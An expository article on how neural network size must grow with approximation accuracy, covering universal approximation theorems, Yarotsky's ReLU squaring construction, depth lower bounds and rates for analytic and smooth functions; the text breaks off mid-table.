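# How Depth and Width Must Grow with Accuracy: Quantitative Approximation Bounds for Neural Networks

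## What does a quantitative approximation bound say?

A neural network is a function that combines many copies of one simple operation. Training adjusts its numerical parameters to fit data. Approximation theory studies which functions a network can come close to, regardless of how it is trained. A quantitative approximation bound relates the size of the network to the error that remains when its parameters have their best values. In their textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, Petersen and Zech (2024) treat approximation as one of three sources of error, along with the search for good parameters and the finite supply of data.

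Around 1990, several mathematicians proved that neural networks can approximate every continuous function, but they did not show how large the networks must be. According to Mukherjee and Talukdar's 2026 survey, *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, Andrew Barron began to answer that question in 1993 with a bound for networks with one hidden layer. Most bounds for deep networks date from 2016 or later.

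### Networks and their size

A neuron with weights w₁, …, w_d and bias b takes inputs x₁, …, x_d and outputs σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b), where σ is a fixed activation function. For the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(z) = max(0, z). A feedforward network arranges neurons in layers, where each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as inputs. The final output is a weighted sum plus a constant, with no activation. Because the graph of ReLU consists of two straight pieces, a ReLU network computes a continuous function whose graph consists of finitely many flat pieces.

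The depth L is the number of hidden layers, which are the layers between input and output. The width N is the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer, and W is the number of weights, including biases. For example, a network in Ye (2026), *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning*, with three inputs, hidden layers of four and five neurons, and one output has (3+1)·4 + (4+1)·5 + (5+1) = 47 weights. In a large fully connected network, most of the weights connect hidden layers to each other, so W is about N²L.

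Papers define depth differently. Mukherjee and Talukdar count only hidden layers, whereas Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, also counts the input and output layers, so a "depth-3" network in that paper has L = 1. Yarotsky also allows connections that skip layers.

Restricting the analysis to ReLU loses little generality. Suppose a network has W weights and some other continuous, piecewise-linear activation with M breakpoints. Yarotsky proved that a ReLU network of the same depth computes exactly the same function with at most (M+1)²W weights. Conversely, on a bounded set of inputs, a network with the other activation can compute the same function as a ReLU network with four times as many weights as the ReLU network has.

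### The universal approximation theorem

For any continuous function f on the unit cube [0,1]^d and any ε > 0, the universal approximation theorem guarantees a network with one hidden layer that differs from f by less than ε at every point of the cube. *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (Cybenko, 1989) proved this for continuous sigmoidal activations, which tend to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* (Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, 1989) proved it for every non-decreasing activation with those limits, continuous or not. Ken-ichi Funahashi published a third proof in the same year. ReLU is not sigmoidal because it grows without limit, but max(0, z) − max(0, z−1) is sigmoidal. Cybenko's theorem therefore also covers ReLU networks, with two ReLU neurons replacing each sigmoidal neuron.

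Hornik (1991) then showed that any continuous, bounded and nonconstant activation is enough. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) showed that, apart from a mild restriction on discontinuities, the theorem holds exactly when the activation is not a polynomial.

One half of that result is immediate. If σ is a polynomial of degree k, every weighted sum of neurons is a polynomial of degree at most k, however many neurons there are. For the other half, take a smooth σ and a single input. The quotient [σ((w+h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)]/h uses two neurons, and as h shrinks it approaches x·σ′(wx + b), the derivative with respect to w. Differentiating k times and setting w = 0 gives x^k times a constant, and some choice of b makes the constant nonzero because σ is not a polynomial. Sums of neurons can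 therefore approximate every power of x, and so every polynomial. By Weierstrass's theorem, polynomials can approximate f as closely as desired. Leshno and colleagues handle rough activations by averaging them into smooth ones, and many inputs by summing functions that each depend on one weighted combination of the inputs. Biases are necessary in general. With σ = sin and no biases, every network computes an odd function, which cannot closely approximate cos x on [−1, 1].

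This argument doesn't give a neuron count, because the degree of the polynomial depends on f and has no upper limit over all continuous functions. Cybenko's proof is even further from giving one, since it assumes that networks can't approximate some function and derives a contradiction. Cybenko ended the paper by asking how many neurons a given accuracy takes, and suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". Hornik and colleagues also left the number open. Proofs of the qualitative theorem are still getting shorter. Peyré (2026), in *Universal approximation from one nonlinearity*, derives it for deep networks from an older theorem of Karel de Leeuw and Yitzhak Katznelson, but also gives no network size.

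No single network size achieves a given error for all continuous functions, so no proof of the universal approximation theorem could supply one. Almira, Lopez-de-Teruel and colleagues (2018) made this precise in *Negative results for approximation using single layer and multilayer feedforward neural networks*. For any schedule by which a ReLU network grows in depth and width, and any sequence of errors that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a continuous function that the network approximates with at least the k-th error at step k, for every k. For example, suppose the network at step k has k layers of k neurons, and the errors are 1/log₁₀ k from k = 2 on. The universal approximation theorem still applies to the resulting function, but an error of 0.01 requires k to be at least 10^100.

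Almira and colleagues also point out that such a result fails for some artificial activations. Namig Guliyev and Vugar Ismailov constructed an activation with which 3d + 2 hidden neurons can approximate any continuous function of d inputs to any accuracy. So a neuron count is meaningful only for an ordinary activation such as ReLU.

### Function classes

A quantitative bound needs an assumption about the target function f. The simplest is that f is Lipschitz, meaning |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y| for all x and y, so its graph is nowhere steeper than C. The weaker Hölder condition replaces the right-hand side with C|x − y|^α, with α between 0 and 1. The square root on [0,1] is Hölder with α = 1/2 but not Lipschitz, because its graph becomes vertical at zero.

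Both conditions extend to derivatives. If s = q + α, where q is a whole number and 0 < α ≤ 1, a function has Hölder smoothness s when its derivatives of order q exist and satisfy the Hölder condition with exponent α. Sobolev classes are defined instead by the size of the derivatives. The space W^{n,∞} contains the functions whose weak derivatives up to order n are bounded. Weak derivatives can exist even for functions with corners, such as |x|. As Yarotsky notes, the functions in W^{n,∞} are exactly those whose derivatives of order n−1 are Lipschitz, so s = n.

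A theorem also needs a cap on the derivatives, since otherwise the class would contain arbitrarily steep functions. The usual class is the unit ball, in which f and all its derivatives up to order s are at most 1 in size. Results for this class extend to any other cap M, because we can divide f by M, approximate the result to accuracy ε/M, and multiply the output by M.

### The simplest case in full

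Let f be a function on [0,1] with Lipschitz constant 1. Yarotsky's paper contains the standard construction. Cut the interval into T equal pieces of length h = 1/T and join the values of f at the endpoints by straight lines. If mₜ is the slope of the line on the piece that starts at t/T, the resulting function is

g(x) = f(0) + m₀σ(x) + (m₁ − m₀)σ(x − 1/T) + … + (m_{T−1} − m_{T−2})σ(x − (T−1)/T).

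Each ReLU is zero to the left of its breakpoint and has constant slope to the right, so each term changes the slope of the sum at one breakpoint by the required amount. The sum is a network with one hidden layer of T neurons. It has 3T + 1 weights: an input weight, a bias and an output weight for each neuron, and one constant added at the end.

For the error, take a point x = a + λh in the piece between a and a + h, with λ between 0 and 1. There g(x) = (1−λ)f(a) + λf(a+h), and therefore

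f(x) − g(x) = (1−λ)[f(x) − f(a)] + λ[f(x) − f(a+h)].

By the Lipschitz condition, the first bracket is at most λh in size and the second at most (1−λ)h. The total is at most 2λ(1−λ)h, which never exceeds h/2, so T = 1/(2ε), rounded up, is enough. Yarotsky uses a slightly cruder estimate and takes T = 1/ε, which has the same order of growth. At ε = 0.01, the sharper estimate gives 50 neurons and 151 weights.

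The same calculation works for a Hölder function with C = 1, where the error is at most (h/2)^α. Setting α = 1/2 assumes less about the target, and the number of neurons needed to guarantee accuracy 0.01 rises from 50 to 5,000.

The network approximates smoother targets more accurately than the Lipschitz bound guarantees. For f(x) = x²/2 and T = 4, the network is g(x) = x/8 + ¼[σ(x − ¼) + σ(x − ½) + σ(x − ¾)]. The Lipschitz bound on its error is 1/8, but the largest actual error is 1/128. For any T, the largest error for this f is 1/(8T²), so 36 neurons are enough for an accuracy of 10⁻⁴, whereas the Lipschitz bound guarantees that accuracy only with 5,000.

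### What counts as error

Unless a theorem names another norm, ε is the uniform error, the largest difference between the target f and the network g anywhere on the cube. The main alternative is the L^p error, the p-th root of the average of |f − g|^p. On the unit cube, the L^p error is never larger than the uniform error, so an upper bound on network size for uniform error also holds for L^p error. A lower bound for L^p error also holds for uniform error.

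A network can have a small average error even when its uniform error cannot be small. Let f jump from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2. A ReLU network is continuous, so its uniform error is at least 1/2 whatever its size. But two neurons can form a ramp of width δ centred on the jump, with an average error of δ/4. Two neurons are therefore enough to reach any positive L¹ accuracy, although the weights grow like 1/δ. Cybenko similarly observed that a continuous network used for classification must misclassify some points near a boundary, but the total volume of these points can be made arbitrarily small.

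Some norms are stricter than the uniform norm because they include derivatives. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026), a review, uses the L² norm for regression. For the Deep Ritz method, which solves differential equations with a neural network, it uses the H¹ norm, which also averages the squared error in the slopes. In the interpolation of x²/2, the values are off by at most 1/(8T²), but the slopes are off by up to 1/(2T). Accuracy 10⁻⁴ therefore takes 36 neurons for the values alone and 5,000 for the slopes.

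### Who chooses what, and when

A bound also depends on the order of the choices. In the usual order, which Ye spells out, we fix the class and the accuracy ε first, then an architecture, meaning the neurons and their connections without the weights. We then take a target f from the class and choose weights that may depend on f. The same architecture must therefore work for every f in the class, with some choice of weights that brings the error down to ε.

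Interpolation more than meets this requirement. The input weights and biases are the same for every f. Only the output weights and the final constant change, and they depend linearly on the values of f. At a fixed T, a small change in the target therefore changes them only slightly, a property called continuous weight selection.

If the architecture may also depend on f, smaller networks can suffice. For example, Yarotsky constructed such networks for Lipschitz functions on [0,1] with four hidden layers and at most c/(ε ln(1/ε)) weights, where c is a fixed constant. Interpolation needs more weights by a factor of order ln(1/ε).

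An upper bound on the required size shows that some network of that size suffices, while a lower bound shows that no network below a certain size does. When one architecture must work for a whole class of functions, a lower bound means that for every architecture below that size, the class contains a function that the architecture cannot approximate to within ε with any choice of weights. This function may depend on the architecture and on ε, so a lower bound for the class does not imply a lower bound for any particular member. For example, x²/2 is much easier to approximate than the Lipschitz class it belongs to.

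The failure of one construction does not prove a lower bound. For example, a zigzag of slope ±1 can be zero at every breakpoint t/T and peak halfway between neighbouring breakpoints. Interpolating it at those breakpoints gives the zero function, with a maximum error of 1/(2T). But a network with 2T neurons and breakpoints at the zigzag's corners computes it exactly. Proving a lower bound requires ruling out every choice of weights, which usually takes quite different mathematics.

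### Reading a rate

Some papers bound the error as a function of the number of weights W, and others bound W as a function of the error. If the error is at most C·W^(−p), then W = (C/ε)^(1/p) weights are enough for accuracy ε. The exponent p is the approximation rate. Interpolation of a Lipschitz function has error 1/(2T) with W = 3T + 1, so p = 1 and W grows like 1/ε. For targets of smoothness s with d inputs, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* gives, up to logarithmic factors, an error of order W^(−s/d), so p = s/d and W grows like ε^(−d/s).

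Halving the error multiplies W by 2^(1/p). This factor is 2 when p = 1, but 1,024 for a Lipschitz function of ten inputs, where p = 1/10. This exponential growth in the number of inputs, d, is called the curse of dimensionality.

Bounds stated in order-of-magnitude notation usually omit constant factors that depend on d and s, and these can be large. In the ReLU theorem on which the review relies, the width contains a factor of 3^d, which is 59,049 at d = 10.

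For some targets, the error bound falls exponentially with W, like e^(−cW), so W needs to grow only in proportion to ln(1/ε). The table compares this growth with three powers of 1/ε, with all constants set to 1. The last column corresponds to p = 1/5, which applies to Lipschitz functions of five inputs, for example.

| Accuracy ε | ln(1/ε) | ε^(−1/2) | ε^(−1) | ε^(−5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 4.6 | 10 | 100 | 10¹⁰ |
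| 10⁻⁴ | 9.2 | 100 | 10,000 | 10²⁰ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | 10,000 | 10⁸ | 10⁴⁰ |

Under logarithmic growth, each additional correct decimal digit adds the same number of weights, about 2.3 in the table's units. Under a power law, each digit instead multiplies the number of weights by about 3 in the third column and by 100,000 in the last.

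## When does network size grow only with the logarithm of the accuracy?

The simplest curved function for which network size grows only logarithmically with accuracy is x². Yarotsky published the standard ReLU construction for it in 2016, and many later bounds for smooth functions use this construction as a component. It applies one simple function repeatedly, which produces exponentially many straight pieces from a few neurons per layer.

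### Squaring a number

The simple function is the tent,

g(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½) + 2σ(x − 1),

which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. On [0,1] the third ReLU is always zero, so two neurons are enough there.

Let g_s be the tent function g applied s times, so that g₂(x) = g(g(x)). As x goes from 0 to ½, g(x) rises from 0 to 1, so g₂ traces a complete tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, g(x) falls back to 0, and g₂ traces a second tent. Each further application doubles the number of tents, so g_s has 2^(s−1) of them.

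A weighted sum of these sawtooth functions gives x². Write F(x) = x − x². On the left half of the interval, where g(x) = 2x,

¼g(x) + ¼F(g(x)) = x/2 + (2x − 4x²)/4 = x − x² = F(x).

The identity also holds on the right half, because replacing x with 1 − x changes neither F nor g. Applying it again to F(g(x)), and so on until there are m sawtooth terms, gives

x − x² = g₁(x)/4 + g₂(x)/4² + … + g_m(x)/4^m + F(g_m(x))/4^m.

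Dropping the last term gives the approximation f_m(x) = x − Σ g_s(x)/4^s, where s runs from 1 to m. The dropped term is the exact error, and since F stays between 0 and ¼, f_m(x) is never below x² and exceeds it by at most 2^(−2m−2). Huang and Zhang (2026) start from this exact error term in *Neural Approximation by Function Composition*. Yarotsky reached the same bound by observing that f_m interpolates x² linearly between multiples of 2^(−m).

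At x = 0.3, for example, the first four sawtooth values are 0.6, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8. The successive approximations are 0.15, 0.1, 0.09375 and 0.090625, and the true square is 0.09.

Nine terms reduce the error to 2^(−20), just under one in a million. A network without skip connections can compute them in nine hidden layers. In each layer, two neurons produce the next sawtooth, and from the second layer on, a third carries the running total. The network has 26 neurons and 101 weights. Each further layer adds 12 weights and divides the error by four.

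With one hidden layer, each neuron adds at most one breakpoint. Over an interval of length h, the maximum error of any straight-line approximation to x² is at least h²/8. Among T pieces, at least one has length 1/T or more, so the error is at least 1/(8T²). An accuracy of one in a million therefore requires at least 354 pieces, which takes at least 353 neurons and 1,060 weights. For an accuracy of 10⁻¹², the deep network needs 19 hidden layers and 221 weights, while the shallow one needs more than a million weights.

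Huang and Zhang proved that no other zigzag can replace the tent to give x³ or sin x in the same way. They considered any continuous function that has finitely many straight pieces and maps [0,1] into itself. The function is applied repeatedly, and the results are added with geometrically shrinking weights. If the sum has three continuous derivatives, it is a polynomial of degree at most two. If its degree is exactly two, the error after m terms cannot shrink faster than 4^(−m), the rate the tent achieves. The theorem restricts only sums of this kind, and ReLU networks can approximate other functions through multiplication.

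### From squares to products and polynomials

Multiplication follows from the identity xy = ½[(x+y)² − x² − y²]. The squaring network accepts inputs between 0 and 1, so the numbers must first be rescaled. Suppose |x| and |y| are at most M, and let q be the approximate square. Then

xy ≈ 2M²[q(|x+y|/2M) − q(|x|/2M) − q(|y|/2M)],

where two ReLUs supply each absolute value, since |z| = σ(z) + σ(−z). Yarotsky's paper prints the factor in front as M²/8, which would give xy/16 instead of xy. With the correct factor, an error of at most δ in q leads to an error of at most 6M²δ in the product, so δ = ε/(6M²) is accurate enough. The misprint affects only constants, and the size still grows like ln(1/ε) for fixed M. The output is exactly zero when either input is zero, because q(0) = 0 and the other two terms cancel.

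Liang and Srikant (2016), in *Why Deep Neural Networks for Function Approximation?*, obtained the same order of growth for x² at about the same time with a different construction. Their networks contain step neurons, which output 0 or 1, as well as ReLUs. A chain of step neurons computes the binary digits of x. A single ReLU can then multiply a digit b by a number y between 0 and 2 exactly, because b·y = max(0, 2(b−1) + y).

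Repeated multiplication gives higher powers. *Exponential Convergence of the Deep Neural Network Approximation for Analytic Functions* (E and Wang, 2018) bounds the error for inputs between −1 and 1. A product of p inputs takes p − 1 multiplications. Each multiplication adds its own error but does not enlarge the error from the previous result, because the new factor is at most 1 in absolute value. If every squaring network has m layers, the total error is at most 3(p−1)·4^(−m).

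A polynomial is a weighted sum of such products. A polynomial of degree 5 in three variables, for instance, has at most 56 terms. Since the number of terms doesn't depend on ε, the network for any fixed polynomial needs only on the order of ln(1/ε) weights.

Depth also helps when a polynomial has many inputs. To multiply n numbers, a network can multiply them in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on, which takes n − 1 multiplications in about log₂ n rounds. Rolnick and Tegmark (2017), in *The power of deeper networks for expressing natural functions*, proved that for natural classes of polynomials the number of neurons needed grows linearly with n in deep networks but exponentially in networks with one hidden layer. They also gave evidence, but not a proof, that with k hidden layers the growth is exponential in n^(1/k).

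### Why the depth has to grow

A ReLU network of fixed depth cannot match these sizes, even for x². This can be proved by counting the straight pieces in the network's output. Consider a network with one input, L hidden layers and U neurons in total. A neuron in the first layer computes a function with at most two pieces. A neuron in a later layer adds up at most U functions from earlier layers. If each has at most P pieces, the sum has at most UP, because it can bend only where one of its terms bends. The ReLU can then cut each piece in two where the sum crosses zero, giving at most 2UP pieces. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of pieces by at most 2U, so the output has at most (2U)^L pieces. Matus Telgarsky proved a version of this lemma in 2015, and Yarotsky extended it to networks whose connections skip layers.

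Now let f be any target on the cube that has a continuous second derivative and is not linear. Somewhere in the cube there is a line segment along which f always curves the same way. Measure position along the segment by a number from 0 to 1, and suppose that the second derivative of f is at least c > 0 there. (If f curves downwards, the same argument applies to −f.) Restricted to the segment, the network still has at most (2U)^L pieces, so one piece has length h ≥ (2U)^(−L). On that piece, let r be the difference between f and the network. Since the network is straight there, r has second derivative at least c, and the average of r at the two ends exceeds its value at the midpoint by at least ch²/8. If the error is at most ε, this excess is at most 2ε. Therefore ε ≥ ch²/16, and

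U ≥ ½·(c/(16ε))^(1/(2L)).

With one hidden layer the number of neurons must grow at least like ε^(−1/2), with two like ε^(−1/4), and with ten like ε^(−1/20). Adding layers shrinks the exponent, but at any fixed depth the number of neurons must still grow at least as fast as a power of 1/ε. This lower bound applies to each individual nonlinear target with a continuous second derivative, not just to a class of targets as a whole.

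Rearranging the same inequality to L·log₂(2U) ≥ ½·log₂(c/(16ε)) shows how quickly the depth L must increase. If U grows only like a power of ln(1/ε), L must grow at least like ln(1/ε)/ln ln(1/ε). The squaring network, whose depth is proportional to ln(1/ε), is therefore not much deeper than necessary.

Even with unlimited depth, the number of neurons must grow at least logarithmically with the accuracy. Liang and Srikant proved this for strongly convex targets, whose upward curvature is everywhere at least some fixed positive amount. The bound has a short proof for ReLU networks with one input. Such a network is linear once we fix which neurons are active and which output zero, and the inputs that produce this pattern form a single interval. U neurons have at most 2^U such patterns, so the network has at most 2^U linear pieces. Approximating x² to an accuracy of one in a million requires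 354 pieces and therefore at least nine neurons, compared with 26 in the construction above.

These limits arise because ReLU is piecewise linear, and smooth activations avoid them. *On the approximation of functions by tanh neural networks* (2021) obtained exponential convergence for analytic functions with only two hidden layers. Huang and Zhang note that a fixed number of neurons with a suitable smooth activation can approximate multiplication to any accuracy, if the weights may grow without limit as the error shrinks. Their own construction uses the activation √(1 + max(0, t)²) − 1 and keeps the weights bounded. Its error for x² shrinks doubly exponentially with depth, so the depth grows only like ln ln(1/ε).

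### A target that defeats shallow networks at coarse accuracy

For x², the advantage of depth becomes large only at high accuracy, but Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, constructed functions that shallow networks cannot approximate even roughly. For every whole number k ≥ 1, a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 hidden layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons computes one such function. Every ReLU network with at most k hidden layers and at most 2^k neurons approximates that function with a mean absolute error of at least 1/64 over the unit cube.

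The target is the tent function applied k³ + 4 times to the first input, with the other inputs ignored. It crosses ½ at 2^(k³+4) evenly spaced points. The shallower network has at most (2·2^k)^k = 2^(k²+k) pieces by the piece count, and each piece crosses ½ at most once. The network therefore stays on one side of ½ over long stretches where the target crosses repeatedly, so the two are on opposite sides for a substantial share of the inputs. Between crossings, the target's average distance from ½ is ¼. Telgarsky's calculation, which favors the shallow network, gives a lower bound of 1/64 on the mean error.

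The exponential gap appears only for fairly large k. Up to k = 12, the target network has more neurons than the networks that the theorem rules out. At k = 20, the target has 24,012 neurons in 16,008 layers, and no network with 20 hidden layers and 1,048,576 neurons approximates it closely.

*A Study of the Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) raised the lower bound on the size of the shallow network from order 2^k to order 2^(k²) for the same pair of depths. This bound applies only to ReLU networks, while Telgarsky's theorem also covers networks whose neurons compute piecewise polynomials or maxima, and sums of decision trees.

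Mukherjee and Talukdar point out that the separation already occurs with one input, so it depends on an extremely steep target rather than on high-dimensional geometry. Telgarsky noted in an earlier paper, *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015), that k applications of the tent produce a slope of 2^k. The slope in the 2016 theorem is therefore 2^(k³+4), or about two billion for k = 3. If we scale down the height of that target until its slope is 1, its teeth are less than a billionth high, and a constant function approximates it almost perfectly. The theorem thus proves that some functions need depth, but it gives no reason to expect that a target with moderate slopes needs depth at coarse accuracy.

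### Analytic functions

A function is analytic if, near every point, it equals its Taylor series. Examples include e^x, sin x and, on [0,1], 1/(1+x). Polynomials approximate such functions with an error that falls exponentially with the degree, so a degree proportional to ln(1/ε) is enough for an error of ε. A network can then compute the polynomial.

A rough count shows how many weights the network needs. A polynomial of degree p in d inputs has on the order of p^d terms. Each term takes up to p − 1 multiplications, and each multiplication takes on the order of ln(1/ε) weights. Since p is proportional to ln(1/ε), the total is on the order of (ln(1/ε))^(d+2) weights. Growth like a fixed power of the logarithm is called polylogarithmic. It is slower than any positive power of 1/ε, but the exponent d + 2 increases with the number of inputs.

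Liang and Srikant proved the first bound of this kind for ReLU networks with step neurons. Their main theorem covers functions on [0,1] whose n-th derivative is at most n! in size, such as 1/(1+x). Interpolating such a function at suitably chosen points gives a polynomial of degree N with error at most 2^(−N). The resulting network achieves error ε with on the order of ln(1/ε) layers and (ln(1/ε))² ReLUs.

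E and Wang used ReLUs only and allowed several inputs. They assumed that one power series represents f on the whole cube [−1,1]^d and converges absolutely there, and they bounded the error on the smaller cube [−1+δ, 1−δ]^d. A network of width d + 4 achieves an error of 2ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients if its depth is

[e·(ln(1/ε)/(dδ) + 1)]^(2d).

With δ = ½ and ε = 10⁻⁶, this formula gives 2.6 million layers for two inputs and 46 billion for four. The constants are crude, but E and Wang also describe the result as significant only in low dimension.

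The assumption about the power series excludes many analytic functions. For example, 1/(1+25x²) is analytic on all of [−1,1], but its Taylor series at 0 converges only for |x| < 1/5, because the function becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers ±i/5 and a Taylor series cannot converge beyond the nearest such point. A 2021 paper by Joost Opschoor, Christoph Schwab and Jakob Zech removed this restriction by using Legendre polynomials, which approximate f over the whole interval at once. The function then only has to extend analytically to some ellipse, possibly a very thin one, around the interval in the complex plane.

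According to Huang and Zhang's comparison, the networks of Opschoor, Schwab and Zech need on the order of (ln(1/ε))^(d+1) weights, and the bound holds on the full cube and also covers the error in the first derivatives. With powers of ReLU as activations, the exponent falls from d + 1 to d, because these networks can compute products exactly and don't need extra weights to approximate them.

### Depth counts for more than width

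The bounds so far give one network shape for each accuracy. Lai, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Approximation of Analytic Functions by ReLU Neural Networks with Adjustable Depth*, let width and depth vary separately. They consider functions that extend to a fixed elliptical region of complex inputs and stay below a fixed size there. In July 2026 they proved that networks with width proportional to N and depth proportional to L can approximate every such function with an error of order

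N^(−C·L^τ),

where C is a positive constant and τ depends on how the width grows relative to the depth. Suppose that N grows slightly faster than L^κ, for some κ between 0 and d. Then τ is (κ+1)/(d+2) for κ up to 1/(d+1). It equals κ from there up to 1/d, and (κ+1)/(d+1) from 1/d up to d. For two inputs the formula gives these values:

| Width N grows roughly like | τ |
|---|---|
| constant | 1/4 |
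| L^(1/3) | 1/3 |
| L^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| L | 2/3 |
| L² | 1 |

The number of correct digits in the error bound is proportional to L^τ·ln N, where L is the depth and N is the width. When τ = 1, doubling the depth doubles the number of digits, as long as the network remains wide enough. Achieving the same gain through width alone requires squaring N, for example from 1,000 to a million. For targets with only finitely many derivatives, width and depth instead enter the corresponding bounds symmetrically.

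At constant width, the depth needed grows like (ln(1/ε))^(d+2), the same order as the rough count above. This improves on E and Wang's exponent of 2d when there are more than two inputs. With N slightly above L^d, Lai and colleagues nearly match the number of weights in Opschoor, Schwab and Zech's theorem.

Lai and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For every width N and depth L, the class contains a function that no network of that size can approximate with an error below a constant times N^(−2L). So no construction can achieve an error like e^(−NL), in which width would count for as much as depth. The bound has this form because a network has at most about (CN)^L pieces, for some constant C, and P pieces leave an error of order at least 1/P² on a curved target.

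The upper and lower bounds match when N is about L^d, apart from the constant in the exponent and a factor of (ln L)² in the depth. Elsewhere they differ. For example, at constant width the lower bound falls like e^(−cL), while the best error the theorem guarantees falls only like e^(−cL^(1/(d+2))).

### Which targets qualify

Any fixed polynomial needs only logarithmic size. Analytic functions need at most polylogarithmic size, and several results extend this beyond functions that are analytic everywhere:

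- *Gevrey functions.* These are smooth functions whose n-th derivatives may grow like (n!)^δ with δ ≥ 1, up to a factor that is exponential in n. The case δ = 1 is the analytic one, while e^(−1/x), set to 0 at x = 0, has δ = 2 on [0,1] and is not analytic at 0. *Deep ReLU Network Expression Rates for Option Prices* (2021) uses bounds in which the size grows like a power of ln(1/ε), with an exponent governed by the larger of 2δ and δd + 1.
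- *Functions with isolated singularities.* *Exponential ReLU Neural Network Approximation Rates for Point and Edge Singularities* (2020) proved exponential rates for functions that are analytic except at known points or edges. One application is the calculation of electron structure in molecules, where the singularities are at the atomic nuclei.
- *Steep exponentials.* The function e^(−x/η) drops sharply near zero when η is small, and its n-th derivative reaches η^(−n). According to *Neural Networks for Singular Perturbations* (2026), networks with on the order of (ln(1/ε))² weights are enough, with a constant that doesn't depend on η.

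A fixed number of derivatives is not enough to guarantee polylogarithmic size. Liang and Srikant's theorem requires the target to have more derivatives as the accuracy increases. At ε = 10⁻⁶ the target must have 22 that satisfy the bound, and the required number grows without limit as ε tends to zero.

The reason is that a function with n bounded derivatives can contain many small, independent details. A bump of width h can have a height of about h^n. Bumps of height ε can therefore be as narrow as about ε^(1/n), and about ε^(−d/n) of them fit side by side in the cube. Each can be present or absent regardless of the others. With one input, two derivatives and ε = 10⁻⁶, there are about a thousand such bumps, and at ε = 10⁻⁸ there are about ten thousand. A network architecture that works for the whole class must be able to reproduce every combination of bumps, and polylogarithmically many weights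 cannot do that. Analytic functions cannot contain separate bumps like these, because an analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. Gevrey functions with δ > 1 can, but the height of a bump must shrink faster than any power of its width, so far fewer bumps of height ε fit into the cube.

Adapting the architecture to the individual target doesn't remove the obstacle. Yarotsky proved that for every d and n there is a single function with n bounded derivatives that requires at least cε^(−d/(9n)) neurons, for some constant c > 0, at arbitrarily small values of ε. This holds even if we choose a new architecture for each accuracy.

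Some functions with few derivatives still need only on the order of ln(1/ε) weights. One example is |x|³, which is not analytic because its third derivative jumps from −6 to 6 at zero. It needs so few weights because it is the product of |x|, which two ReLUs compute exactly, and x².

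## How large a network does a function with a given number of derivatives need?

Yarotsky's paper also gives an upper bound for functions with only a fixed number of derivatives. Let s be a whole number, and take all functions on the cube [0,1]^d whose derivatives up to order s are at most 1 in size. Yarotsky proved that for every ε between 0 and 1, one ReLU architecture can approximate every function in this class to accuracy ε. Its depth is at most c(ln(1/ε) + 1), and it has at most

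c·ε^(−d/s)·(ln(1/ε) + 1)

weights, where c depends on d and s but not on ε. Apart from the logarithm, halving the error multiplies the number of weights by 2 for two inputs and two derivatives, by about 1.4 for two inputs and four derivatives, and by 32 for ten inputs and two derivatives.

### A grid of local polynomials

The proof approximates f by a different polynomial in each small region of the cube and blends neighbouring polynomials. It divides each side of the cube into T steps, which gives a grid of (T+1)^d points, and places a bump around each point. With one input, the bump at t/T is a trapezoid that has height 1 up to a distance of 1/(3T) from the grid point and then falls linearly to 0 at a distance of 2/(3T). The next bump rises exactly where this one falls, so the bumps add up to 1 everywhere. With d inputs, each bump is a product of d trapezoids, one per coordinate, and the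 sum is still 1.

At each grid point a, let P_a be the Taylor polynomial of f of degree s − 1. For s = 2 this is the linear function with the same value and slopes as f at a. Multiplying each polynomial by its bump φ_a and adding the results gives

f₁(x) = Σ φ_a(x)·P_a(x).

At any x, at most 2^d of the bumps are nonzero, and their grid points are all within 1/T of x in every coordinate. Taylor's theorem bounds the error of each of these polynomials at x by (d^s/s!)·T^(−s). Yarotsky adds up 2^d such errors, so f₁ differs from f by at most

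2^d·(d^s/s!)·T^(−s).

Setting this bound equal to ε/2 makes T proportional to ε^(−1/s), and the number of grid points proportional to ε^(−d/s).

The other half of ε covers the error the network makes in computing f₁, which is a sum of at most d^s(T+1)^d terms. Each term is a Taylor coefficient times a product of at most d + s − 1 factors, each a trapezoid or a difference x_k − a_k. ReLUs compute the factors exactly, and the multiplication network from the previous section multiplies them approximately. If each multiplication has error at most δ, the error of one product is at most (d+s)δ.

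The multiplication network outputs exactly zero when one of its inputs is zero, so each term contributes nothing outside its bump. At most 2^d·d^s terms therefore contribute at any point, which limits how much the errors can add up even when the sum has thousands of terms. Choosing δ = ε/(2^(d+1)·d^s·(d+s)) keeps the combined error below ε/2. Each product then takes on the order of ln(1/ε) layers and weights, and the network computes all the products in parallel.

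The target function affects only the Taylor coefficients, which appear as output weights. The rest of the network is the same for every function in the class.

### What the constants amount to

The proof gives an explicit grid size,

T = (2^(d+1)·d^s/(s!·ε))^(1/s), rounded up.

For d = 2, s = 2 and ε = 0.01, the grid has 40 steps per side, and the network consists of 4·41² = 6,724 subnetworks. Each subnetwork performs up to two multiplications, and each multiplication takes a few hundred weights, so the network has a few million weights. For d = 10 and the same s and ε, the grid has 3,200 steps per side and the network has about 1.1·10³⁷ subnetworks, although ε^(−d/s) is only 10¹⁰.

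These numbers are for one construction, and the theorem does not show that a network needs to be so large. Much of the size comes from loose estimates in the proof. The bumps are never negative and add up to 1, so f₁ is a weighted average of the local polynomials. Its error can't exceed the largest error among the polynomials it averages, so the factor 2^d is unnecessary. The bumps also extend only 2/(3T) from their grid points, but the proof uses 1/T. Finally, a linear function of ten variables has 11 coefficients, but the proof uses d^s = 100. The table shows the effect of tightening all three estimates for s = 2 and ε = 0.01.

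| | d = 2 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ε^(−d/s) | 100 | 10¹⁰ |
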